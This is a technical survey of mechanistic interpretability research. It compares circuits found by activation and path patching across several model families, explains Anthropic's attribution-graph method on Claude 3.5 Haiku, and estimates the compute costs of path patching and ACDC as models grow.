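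In Qwen2.5-7B, none of the ten strongest heads is in layer 0. We would expect this if the layer-0 head does the same thing on every prompt, because patching would then miss it. The result is not conclusive, because the patching covered only the last token and a layer-0 head could act at earlier tokens. Path patching did find a weak connection (a score of 0.04) from a layer-0 head to the strongest head.

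Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) make a wider but rougher comparison in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduces a software library called CircuitKIT. They ran EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that Tigges and colleagues had used on Pythia, on six models from different families. Each circuit kept 70% of the model's components. The table gives the share of performance that remained when they set the other components to zero.

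| Model | Attention | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | standard | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4b | standard | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | standard | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | grouped-query | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | grouped-query | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped-query | 0.80 | 0.96 |

In Llama and Gemma, 70% of the components preserve only a third or a quarter of the performance on indirect object identification (IOI). That should be more than enough components to contain the IOI circuit if grouped-query attention (GQA) concentrated it in one or two heads. Qwen2.5 does well, but so does Phi-2, which uses standard attention. On the greater-than task, models with GQA and models with standard attention do about equally well.

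These scores measure concentration only indirectly, because setting components to zero can disrupt a model even when those components carry nothing specific to the task, and EAP-IG may have ranked the components badly. When Seth and colleagues swapped in activations from corrupted prompts instead of zeros, every circuit recovered at least 91% of the performance. They also report that circuits found on different samples of prompts overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92, but two random sets that each contain 70% of a model's components would overlap by about 0.54.

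Qwen2.5 may well have unusually concentrated circuits, but the evidence does not support attributing this to GQA. GQA may still contribute, but whether a particular family shows the effect may depend on its training.

### What carries over within a family

The number-comparison study gives a better picture of Qwen than the IOI result does. In all four Qwen models, the strongest head is between 61% and 67% of the way up through the layers, although the models come from two generations and range from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. For this task, relative depth would have helped locate the head in a larger Qwen model.

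Bhardia and colleagues also claim that the connections are the same throughout the family. In Qwen2.5-3B, one head in layer 20 feeds the two strongest heads in layer 24, with path-patching scores of 0.15 and 0.10. In Qwen3-1.7B, a head in layer 15 feeds the two strongest heads in layer 17, with scores of 0.25 and 0.15. The match is good in these two models but weak in the others. The highest score in Qwen3-4B is only 0.02, and the connections listed there involve head 6 of layer 22, although activation patching had picked out head 5. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top connection does not involve the strongest head.

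Their other evidence that Qwen differs from Llama and Gemma is when the answer appears in the residual stream. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, and plotted the activations along the first two. In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped before the layer with the strongest heads and separated after it. In Llama, the prompts had already separated by layer 13, two layers before the strongest head, which suggests that this head passes on an answer computed by earlier components. But two directions are only a small part of the residual stream, and Qwen could already hold the answer before its strongest heads, in a direction along which the activations vary less.

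Syllogisms have been tested on more model families, including models small enough to fail. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) used prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", for which the right answer is C. They worked out a circuit in GPT-2 Medium. Early heads tend to repeat the first premise, which would give B. A head in layer 11 detects that B occurs twice and suppresses it, and later mover heads bring C to the end of the prompt. This resembles the IOI circuit, which also works partly by suppressing a repeated item.

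They then looked for the same pattern in other models. Accuracy here is how often a model gives C a higher probability than B, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Accuracy with letters | Pattern compared with GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 19% | erratic |
| Pythia-160m | 0% | erratic |
| Pythia-410m | 99% | compatible |
| Pythia-1b | 30% | compatible |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | compatible |
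| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | variant |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | variant |

Qwen2.5 is called a variant because it suppresses B at the last token, while the compatible models suppress it earlier, at the position of C. Llama uses GQA and the larger Pythia models don't, yet they fall in the same group. Attention design therefore doesn't predict the type of circuit here, and neither does size among models that have a circuit.

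Size does seem to matter among the smallest models. The two smallest Pythia models show no stable pattern, and Pythia-160m gets every prompt wrong, so a researcher who began with either would have found nothing to test in larger models. Within GPT-2, Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in all four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, however, the flow of information to the final answer was reversed, which is consistent with its low accuracy. In the larger models, more heads contributed in more complicated ways. Kim and colleagues suspect that world knowledge interferes more as models grow, but they did not test this directly.

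Pythia-1b has the pattern but gets 70% of the prompts wrong, so having a suppression head is not enough to solve the task. Kim and colleagues chose each model's suppression head by hand, using its patching score and its place in the expected pattern, which makes a match easier to find. The comparison across models supports a shared type of head, but it is much weaker evidence for a shared circuit.

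In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas studied circuits that represent who did what to whom in a sentence. The circuits were compact, with 28 components accounting for about 90% of the measured importance. Only 24% to 51% of the components were conserved across scale, so between about half and three-quarters had to be found again at another model size.

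### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

All the models so far are dense, meaning that every token passes through all of the weights. Many recent large models use a mixture of experts (MoE) instead. These models replace each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and select a few of them for each token. An MoE model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

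Xu compared two dense models, Pythia-1b and OLMo 1B, with an MoE model, OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, choosing 8 of the 64 experts in each layer. For IOI, Xu used attention patterns to select heads of the types Wang and colleagues had described, then replaced the outputs of all the selected heads of one type with their averages. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model's top prediction was the right name.

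| Heads disabled | Pythia-1b | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. Xu concludes that the method carries over from one family to another but the circuit it identifies does not. OLMo and OLMoE are the closest pair, with similar designs and training data, and differ mainly in the use of experts, but their circuits still look different.

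The choice of measure exaggerates the difference. OLMoE gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but its top prediction is the right name on only 58.6%, because some other word often scores higher than both. Its accuracy can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to choosing between the names. Disabling the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference, the usual measure for this task, from 3.95 to 0.95. By that measure, S-inhibition heads matter a great deal in OLMoE too, so this part of the circuit recurs in all three models.

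The Pythia result also conflicts with Tigges and colleagues, who traced over 70% of the direct effect on the logits to name movers and copy suppression heads. Xu selected name movers only by how much they attend to the right name. A head that attends to "Mary" and suppresses it would pass that test, and disabling it would improve performance. Backup heads could also hide the effect of disabling real name movers. Xu's result calls for further caution because GPT-2 Small preferred the right name on just 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, so the prompts or the scoring must differ.

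On the other three tasks (greater-than, continuing a sequence, and recalling which person lives in which city), disabling OLMoE's previous token heads did more damage than disabling any other type. Xu proposes that MoE models in general build their circuits on top of these heads. The evidence so far comes from one MoE model, and previous token heads affected IOI most in Pythia, which is dense. Xu also disabled only attention heads, so the experiments did not test the experts, which are in the MLP layers and are what makes OLMoE different.

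*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) does examine the experts, but in toy models. It compares how dense and MoE networks store features, and finds that features overlap less within individual experts than in dense networks of equivalent size. If large MoE models behave the same way, their experts might be easier to interpret than ordinary MLP layers. However, the toy experiments do not trace a circuit through attention heads and experts together.

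## Attribution graphs in a production model

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on finding circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) set out the method and tested it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used that method to study how Haiku recalls facts, writes rhymes and refuses harmful requests, among other behaviours.

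The researchers found that Haiku shares more of its internal representations between languages than a smaller model does, and that Haiku and the 18-layer model add numbers in much the same way. The papers don't establish whether Haiku has circuits like those for IOI or multiple-choice answering, because explaining those circuits largely means explaining how heads come to attend to the right place, and the new method takes the attention patterns as given.

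### Replacing the MLP layers with features

Whole MLP layers are coarse units for a circuit, and single neurons are often no clearer, because many respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built their circuits from features, which are learned units that are active on few tokens and often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

They found the features by training a transcoder, a separate network that receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Theirs was a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. With x(ℓ) as the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

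a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of D(k→ℓ) · a(k)

E and D are learned weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, which leaves most features inactive. Training minimises the gap between the predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features. Researchers call the resulting set of features a dictionary.

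Replacing all the MLP layers with the predictions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, these were limited to prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a corrected version for each prompt they studied, adding back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as error terms and copying the attention patterns from the original model's run. The corrected version's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt only because of these corrections.

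### From one prompt to a graph

The corrected replacement model is simple enough to take apart. With the attention patterns and the layer normalisation held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a plain multiplication:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The effects on a feature add up to its total input before the threshold is applied. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 has a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, and a "state" feature with activation 3 has a weight of 0.2. They contribute 2 and 0.6, so the "Texas" feature receives 2.6 from these two.

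An attribution graph records all these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each token, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens, and its edges are the effects between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the effects on each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1, put them in a matrix A, and add up the influence that travels along paths of every length:

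B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. Because the model may have several features for the same word, a person then groups features with related meanings and reads the simplified graph.

Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

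The last step is to test the graph on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is activation patching applied to features instead of heads, and it is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

### What the graphs leave out

The missing attention patterns are the most serious gap for comparisons with earlier circuits. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a standard case for an induction head. The graph showed that Haiku predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word, which is what the induction circuit explains.

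Multiple-choice questions caused the same problem. For a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", but did not show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that are active on correct options and strongly affect the answer. These resemble the direction that Wong and colleagues later found at the end of each option in two smaller open models. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that heads use such features to find the right label, but they could not trace that connection.

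One possible remedy is to fine-tune the model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. Barez and colleagues report that Draye and colleagues (2026) did this to a language model. Fewer components then carried each effect from one feature to another, and the attribution graphs became easier to analyse. However, these graphs describe the altered model, which may not compute its answers as the original did.

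Error terms are a second gap, because the graph doesn't show where they come from. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace why Haiku refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know to look for the suppressed features.

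Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and even in those cases they describe only a small part of what the model does. The examples show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are.

### Whether the replacement is evidence about the original

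A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's outputs, but it could compute them differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from the 18-layer model, using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contains a chain of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce each other through successive layers. The cross-layer version collapses the "Copenhagen" features into the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the model does use the longer chain, the simpler graph misrepresents how it works.

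Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test on the original model. Some of these tests are weaker than they look. If researchers freeze the attention patterns and change one feature, its direct effect on the next feature will almost certainly match the graph, because both follow from the same fixed weights. The informative results are the indirect effects on later features and the change in the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues accept this and give most weight to the change in the answer.

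The interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. To make Haiku produce a synonym when the prompt asked for an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "synonym" features at six times their normal level. In other experiments, setting features to zero was often not enough, so they had to use negative values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, and that stronger interventions are needed to make up for the rest. That is plausible, but a very strong intervention could also change the answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

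They also ran broader tests that did not depend on selected examples. Across 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

A stricter test on the 18-layer model applied the same change to the replacement model and the original and compared the results. One layer later, the two models' activations had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The match got much worse over further layers. Larger dictionaries, which reproduce the MLP outputs better, did slightly worse on the direction of the change and much worse on its size. Larger models probably need larger dictionaries, so this problem could grow with scale.

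The evidence for Haiku comes mainly from interventions on individual examples. It is convincing where a swap produces a specific new answer, as with Sacramento, and weaker for long chains of features that nobody tested separately.

### Haiku compared with a smaller model

The clearest difference between the models is in how much they share features between languages. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared the result with the same measure for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers of both models, and it was higher in Haiku, especially between Chinese and either English or French. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic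 says that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

Feature counts depend on the dictionary, but the difference in dictionary size would work against this result. Ameisen and colleagues found that features become more specific as a dictionary grows, which should make them less likely to be active in several languages, and their largest dictionary for Haiku was three times the size of their largest for the 18-layer model. However, Haiku had been fine-tuned and the 18-layer model had not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of model size from that of training. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

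Prompts can also share features without sharing a circuit. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features in the parts of the circuit that seemed independent of language. Of these, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The same computation can thus produce noticeably different graphs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar for circuits from different samples of prompts.

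The models are more alike on addition. For "36+59=", one set of features in Haiku estimates the size of the answer, while another computes its last digit. The second set includes "lookup table" features, such as one that is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

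The 18-layer model has the same families of features and overall structure as Haiku, but its features are less precise. It gets 98.6% of two-digit additions right, against 100% for Haiku, and does much better when the prompt starts with "calc:", which Haiku doesn't need. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the less precise features may explain the errors. They compared the features by plotting when each one is active, but didn't measure how closely the two models' connections match. This is good evidence that the types of feature and the general algorithm transfer, but not that the circuit matches in detail.

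Haiku also uses its addition features outside arithmetic. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active in a list of academic references, where it helps predict the publication year from the volume number and the year the journal was founded. Lindsey and colleagues say this kind of reuse appears to have emerged with scale, but they demonstrate it only in Haiku.

### Do larger models have denser circuits?

Some later authors claim that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate. The figures for the two largest dictionaries seem to support this.

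| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tokens used to train the dictionary | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Error in predicting MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

However, the researchers largely choose the number of active features. It depends on how heavily training penalises active features, and Ameisen and colleagues adjusted this penalty to get between one and a few hundred, which they found easiest to work with. They kept the penalty constant for the 18-layer model but raised it for Haiku as the dictionary grew. The figures of 88 and 235 therefore don't measure how dense the two models' circuits are.

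The error is more suggestive, because Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features and uses more of them at once, yet predicts the MLP outputs less well. Haiku seems harder to describe with features, but even this larger dictionary may be small for the number of concepts Haiku represents. A poor fit also doesn't show that the circuit for any particular task has more parts.

Neither paper compares the size of the graphs for the same task in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues write that the "most consistent finding" of their work is the massive complexity behind even simple responses, but this finding concerns only Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues found that the smaller model's graphs are also complicated, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning. The papers therefore support the claim that circuits in a production model are hard to isolate, but not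 that they are harder to isolate than in a small model.

More parameters need not mean a denser circuit. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Gao and colleagues (2026), who trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero. Among models that performed a task equally well, the larger ones could have much smaller circuits. Ordinary models don't have this restriction, so the result doesn't predict what the circuits in a larger version of Haiku would look like.

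### A large cost per model, then a smaller one per prompt

With attribution graphs, most of a project's computation comes at the start, because researchers have to train a dictionary for the model before drawing any graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computation this training takes for two of Google's open-weight models.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
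| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Hours on one H100 graphics processor | about 210 | about 3,844 |

The larger model is 4.5 times the size of the smaller one, but its dictionary takes 18 times as much compute to train. More features and training tokens account for a factor of 7.5. The rest comes from the larger model's extra width and depth, because a cross-layer feature needs separate output weights for every later layer. Assuming the usual six operations per weight per training token, the two dictionaries would have about 60 billion and 380 billion weights, far more than the models they were trained on.

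The papers give no such figure for Haiku. Its largest dictionary has six times as many features as the one in the Gemma 2 9B estimate and was trained on about five times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same width and depth as Gemma 2 9B, training the dictionary would have taken around 120,000 hours on one H100. A new or heavily fine-tuned model may also need its own dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues trained another one, with 10 million features, to study a model that had been trained to have a hidden goal.

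Ordinary per-layer transcoders have fewer weights per feature and are simpler to train. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did as well or better with the same training compute, because they need fewer features in total. On a prompt about capital cities, cross-layer transcoders also gave shorter paths from input to output, averaging 2.3 steps compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

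Each graph then takes much less computation, though it still requires many passes through the model. Finding all the effects on one feature takes one backward pass, a gradient calculation that runs through the model in reverse. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700. Researchers can reduce the number of passes by starting at the output and following only the most influential features. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues limited their main evaluation to 260 prompts because of the computation involved.

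The greater saving is in people's time. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. The study of multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla took months. These times are not directly comparable, because the Chinchilla team was explaining attention patterns, which attribution graphs omit, across many prompts. Each graph covers one prompt, so checking whether the same circuit handles other prompts requires drawing more graphs and matching their features by hand.

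Outside researchers don't have to train a dictionary if someone has already published one for their model. Anthropic has released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building the graphs, which needs a model with pre-trained transcoders. Its early examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions of the work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. Public dictionaries make it easier to repeat an experiment on the same model, but testing whether the result holds in a larger model requires a dictionary for that model too.

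## What path patching costs as models grow

Path patching needs no trained dictionary, so a researcher can use it on a new model straight away. The compute it needs depends on how many times the model has to run, which varies widely with the question. In Chinchilla, finding which heads act on a few chosen groups of receivers would take hours on one modern GPU. Testing every pair of heads would take months, and testing every neuron on a single long prompt would take more than 20 years.

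### One test, run by run

Suppose we want to know whether an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 Small acts on the queries of the name mover heads. The S-inhibition head is the sender and the queries are the receivers. In the procedure that Wang and colleagues set out, the test takes four runs of the model:

1. Run a prompt with three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to") and store the activations.
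2. Run the original prompt ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") and store the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from run 1 and hold every other head at its output from run 2. The MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute as usual. Save the queries that the name movers would now use.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the name movers' queries with the saved ones. Everything after them recomputes as usual. Measure the logit difference.

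The third run holds the other heads fixed so that they cannot react to the change and pass it on. This also fixes the outputs of the name movers, so a fourth run is needed to measure how the new queries affect the answer. If the logit difference in the fourth run is lower than in run 2, the sender helps the model through those queries.

All tests on the same pair of prompts share the first two runs, and each sender-receiver test then adds two more. Testing a head's direct effect on the logits adds only one, because the receiver is the final state of the residual stream and the third run already gives the answer.

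The two runs per test also don't need to be full runs. Nothing below the sender changes, so the third run could start at the sender's layer and stop at the receiver's, and the fourth could start there. Together they would cover the layers from the sender to the output once. Averaged over all pairs of heads, the sender is about a third of the way up the model, so the two partial runs would take about two-thirds of the compute of one full run. This would cut the compute per test by a factor of three, but only if the software can start the model partway through. The estimates below assume full runs.

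### How the number of tests grows

For a model with L layers of H attention heads each, the number of possible tests depends on whether we ask about heads, pairs of heads or whole paths:

heads = L × H

pairs = H² × L(L − 1)/2

paths = (H + 1)^L

The formula for pairs assumes that a sender must be in an earlier layer than its receiver. There are L(L − 1)/2 ways to choose two different layers, and each layer has H heads. The formula for paths assumes a model without MLP layers. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the H heads or bypasses the heads through the residual stream, which gives H + 1 options.

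| | GPT-2 Small | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Layers × heads per layer | 12 × 12 | 80 × 64 |
| Heads | 144 | 5,120 |
| Pairs of heads | 9,504 | 12,943,360 |
| Paths through heads | about 2 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴⁵ |

The number of pairs of heads is roughly half the square of the number of heads, so doubling the heads about quadruples the pairs. Chinchilla has 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 Small and over 1,300 times as many pairs.

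Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Nobody can test 10¹⁴⁵ paths, or even the roughly 20 trillion in GPT-2 Small, one at a time. Their version of path patching instead checks a whole hypothesis about which paths matter in a single test. All paths outside the hypothesis get the same corrupted prompt, so the software can compute their shared parts once and reuse them.

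They tried this on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. They tested each head in GPT-2 Small separately, ranked the heads by how much each changed the predictions, and added them to the hypothesis in that order. When they counted only paths through 8 of the 144 heads as important, the hypothesis recovered 98% of the model's performance, so they could dismiss trillions of paths with a single test.

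This makes the number of paths much less of an obstacle, but somebody still has to propose the hypothesis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe that work as labour-intensive, and they meant their automatic ranking only as a starting point. A good score also doesn't show that the hypothesis includes every contributing head. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads.

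### From tests to computation

A common rule of thumb is that running a model takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The total is then

operations = tests × runs per test × prompts × tokens per prompt × 2 × parameters

Take 100 prompts of 15 tokens each, about the length of an IOI prompt. Testing every pair of heads would cost

GPT-2 Small: 9,504 × 2 × 100 × 15 × 2 × 124 million ≈ 7 × 10¹⁵

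Chinchilla: 12,943,360 × 2 × 100 × 15 × 2 × 70 billion ≈ 5 × 10²¹

These are estimates from the formula, not measurements. They leave out the two initial runs on each pair of prompts, which add almost nothing to the total. Path patching in Chinchilla takes about 770,000 times as much compute, because each run takes about 560 times as much and there are about 1,360 times as many pairs of components to test.

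To convert operations into time, we assume a speed of about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on one H100, which is what the figures Ameisen and colleagues gave for training dictionaries imply. At that speed, testing every pair takes 14 seconds in GPT-2 Small and about 3,000 hours, or four months, in Chinchilla. The tests don't depend on each other, so 100 processors could finish the Chinchilla tests in just over a day.

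Other questions about Chinchilla take far more or far less compute to answer. The first three rows of the table use the same 100 prompts of 15 tokens, and the last uses one pair of 1,024-token prompts.

| Question about Chinchilla | Runs per prompt pair | Operations | Hours on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which heads matter? | 5,120 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.6 |
| Which heads act on five chosen groups of receivers? | 51,200 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 6 |
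| Which heads act on which other heads? | 25.9 million | 5 × 10²¹ | 3,000 |
| Which neurons matter, at each token position? | 2.7 billion | 4 × 10²³ | 215,000 |

The first and last rows show ordinary activation patching, which takes one run per component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure of 2.7 billion, counting each neuron separately at each token of the prompt, with about 33,000 neurons in each of 80 layers and 1,024 token positions.

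Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the neuron sweep would use as much computation as training a model of Chinchilla's size on 920 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 1.4 trillion tokens, so a complete sweep on a single pair of prompts would take about two-thirds as much computation as training Chinchilla did.

One pair of prompts is rarely enough. Lieberum and colleagues found that the effects of single components in Chinchilla varied widely from prompt to prompt, and Wang and colleagues used more than 200 pairs in GPT-2 Small. Kramár and colleagues warn that averaging over many pairs can multiply the compute needed by a large factor, and longer prompts also increase it. If we used 200 pairs of 100-token multiple-choice questions, the search with five groups of receivers would take about 80 hours instead of 6.

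Even so, 80 hours on one processor is not much for a research project. The estimates fit Nanda's account that manual work and software engineering were the main obstacles in the Chinchilla study. The team used path patching only to answer a specific question about a few heads, so they didn't need to test all 13 million pairs.

### Searching backwards from the output

The five groups in the table are receivers that Wang and colleagues tested while building the IOI circuit. Four come from their main search, which ran from the logits back to the induction heads' keys. The fifth, the S-inhibition heads' keys, led them to the three "fuzzy" heads. They also tested the induction heads' queries but found nothing significant. A backward search like this tests every possible sender for a few receivers and ignores all other pairs. In GPT-2 Small, it reduces the number of tests from 9,504 to about 720.

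The saving depends on someone deciding which heads belong together. Wang and colleagues could treat the name movers as a single receiver because they had concluded from the attention patterns that these heads do the same job. An automatic search starts without these groups, so it may have to treat each head it finds as a separate receiver. If it finds 200 heads in Chinchilla, on average halfway up the model, they have an average of about 2,560 possible senders each, and the search takes about 120 hours on an H100 instead of 6.

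Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, ran an automatic search of this kind on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their program starts with the logits as receiver and tests every head as a sender. It keeps heads whose effects differ from the average by at least a set number of standard deviations, provided at least one effect in that round exceeds a minimum size. These heads become the receivers in later rounds. The standard is stricter for heads in early layers because they are further from the receiver.

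The table gives the number of heads in the circuits they found for three of their five tasks.

| Model | Heads in the model | IOI | Greater-than | Gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 21 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 62 | 20 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 193 | 27 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 121 to 221 | 34 | 125 |

On these tasks, the models with more heads also had larger circuits, although the paper gives two different sizes for the IOI circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. The search therefore takes more compute, because there are more receivers and more senders to test for each one. For IOI, GPT-2 Large has about nine times as many receivers as GPT-2 Small and five times as many heads to test for each, which makes about 46 times as many tests. Each test also runs on a model six times the size, so the search should take nearly 300 times as much compute.

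These circuit sizes aren't reliable counts of the heads the models use, because they depend heavily on the thresholds. Andersen and colleagues considered four values for each of the two thresholds, or 16 combinations, and chose the smallest circuit that kept at least 75% of the model's performance. Where no circuit did, they accepted one that kept less. They say that the computation path patching requires in models like Qwen2.5-7B limited how many settings they could try, and that this is one reason some of their circuits are larger or less accurate than they should be.

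Researchers reduced the computation path patching needs by ruling out some heads before the search. Their method borrows from pruning, which shrinks a model by removing the parts that contribute least. One pruning score picks out heads that are generally important, and another picks out heads whose activity differs between clean and corrupted prompts. Path patching then considers only the heads that rank high on either score, which on average are about 44% of the model's heads. This cut the computation by a factor of 2.5 to 15. However, the faster search recovered only 52% to 78% of the heads in the full search's circuits, depending on the task. Some of the missing heads may have been unnecessary, but on IOI the average performance of the circuits fell from 85% to 72% of the full model's.

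### ACDC and a measured running time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the method that Bayat Makou and colleagues used on Pythia. The program treats a model as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, and works backwards through it:

1. Start with the complete graph and go to the output.
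2. Corrupt one of the edges leading into the current node, by giving it the value it has on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further the model's predictions have moved from those of the complete model. If the change is below a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back.

The measure in step 3 is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. With G as the complete graph, H as the current one and H′ as the same graph with one more edge corrupted, the program removes the edge if

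KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five component types they had described. Conmy and colleagues also found that ACDC failed with some settings, and that in one case the result depended on the order in which it tested the edges. Finding a good circuit can therefore take several complete searches with different thresholds.

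Each search has to test every edge. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) give the number of edges in several models.

| Model | Parameters | Attention heads | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 144 | 32,491 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 512 | 386,713 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 672 | about 720,000 |
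| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 1,024 | 1,592,881 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1,200 | 2,235,025 |

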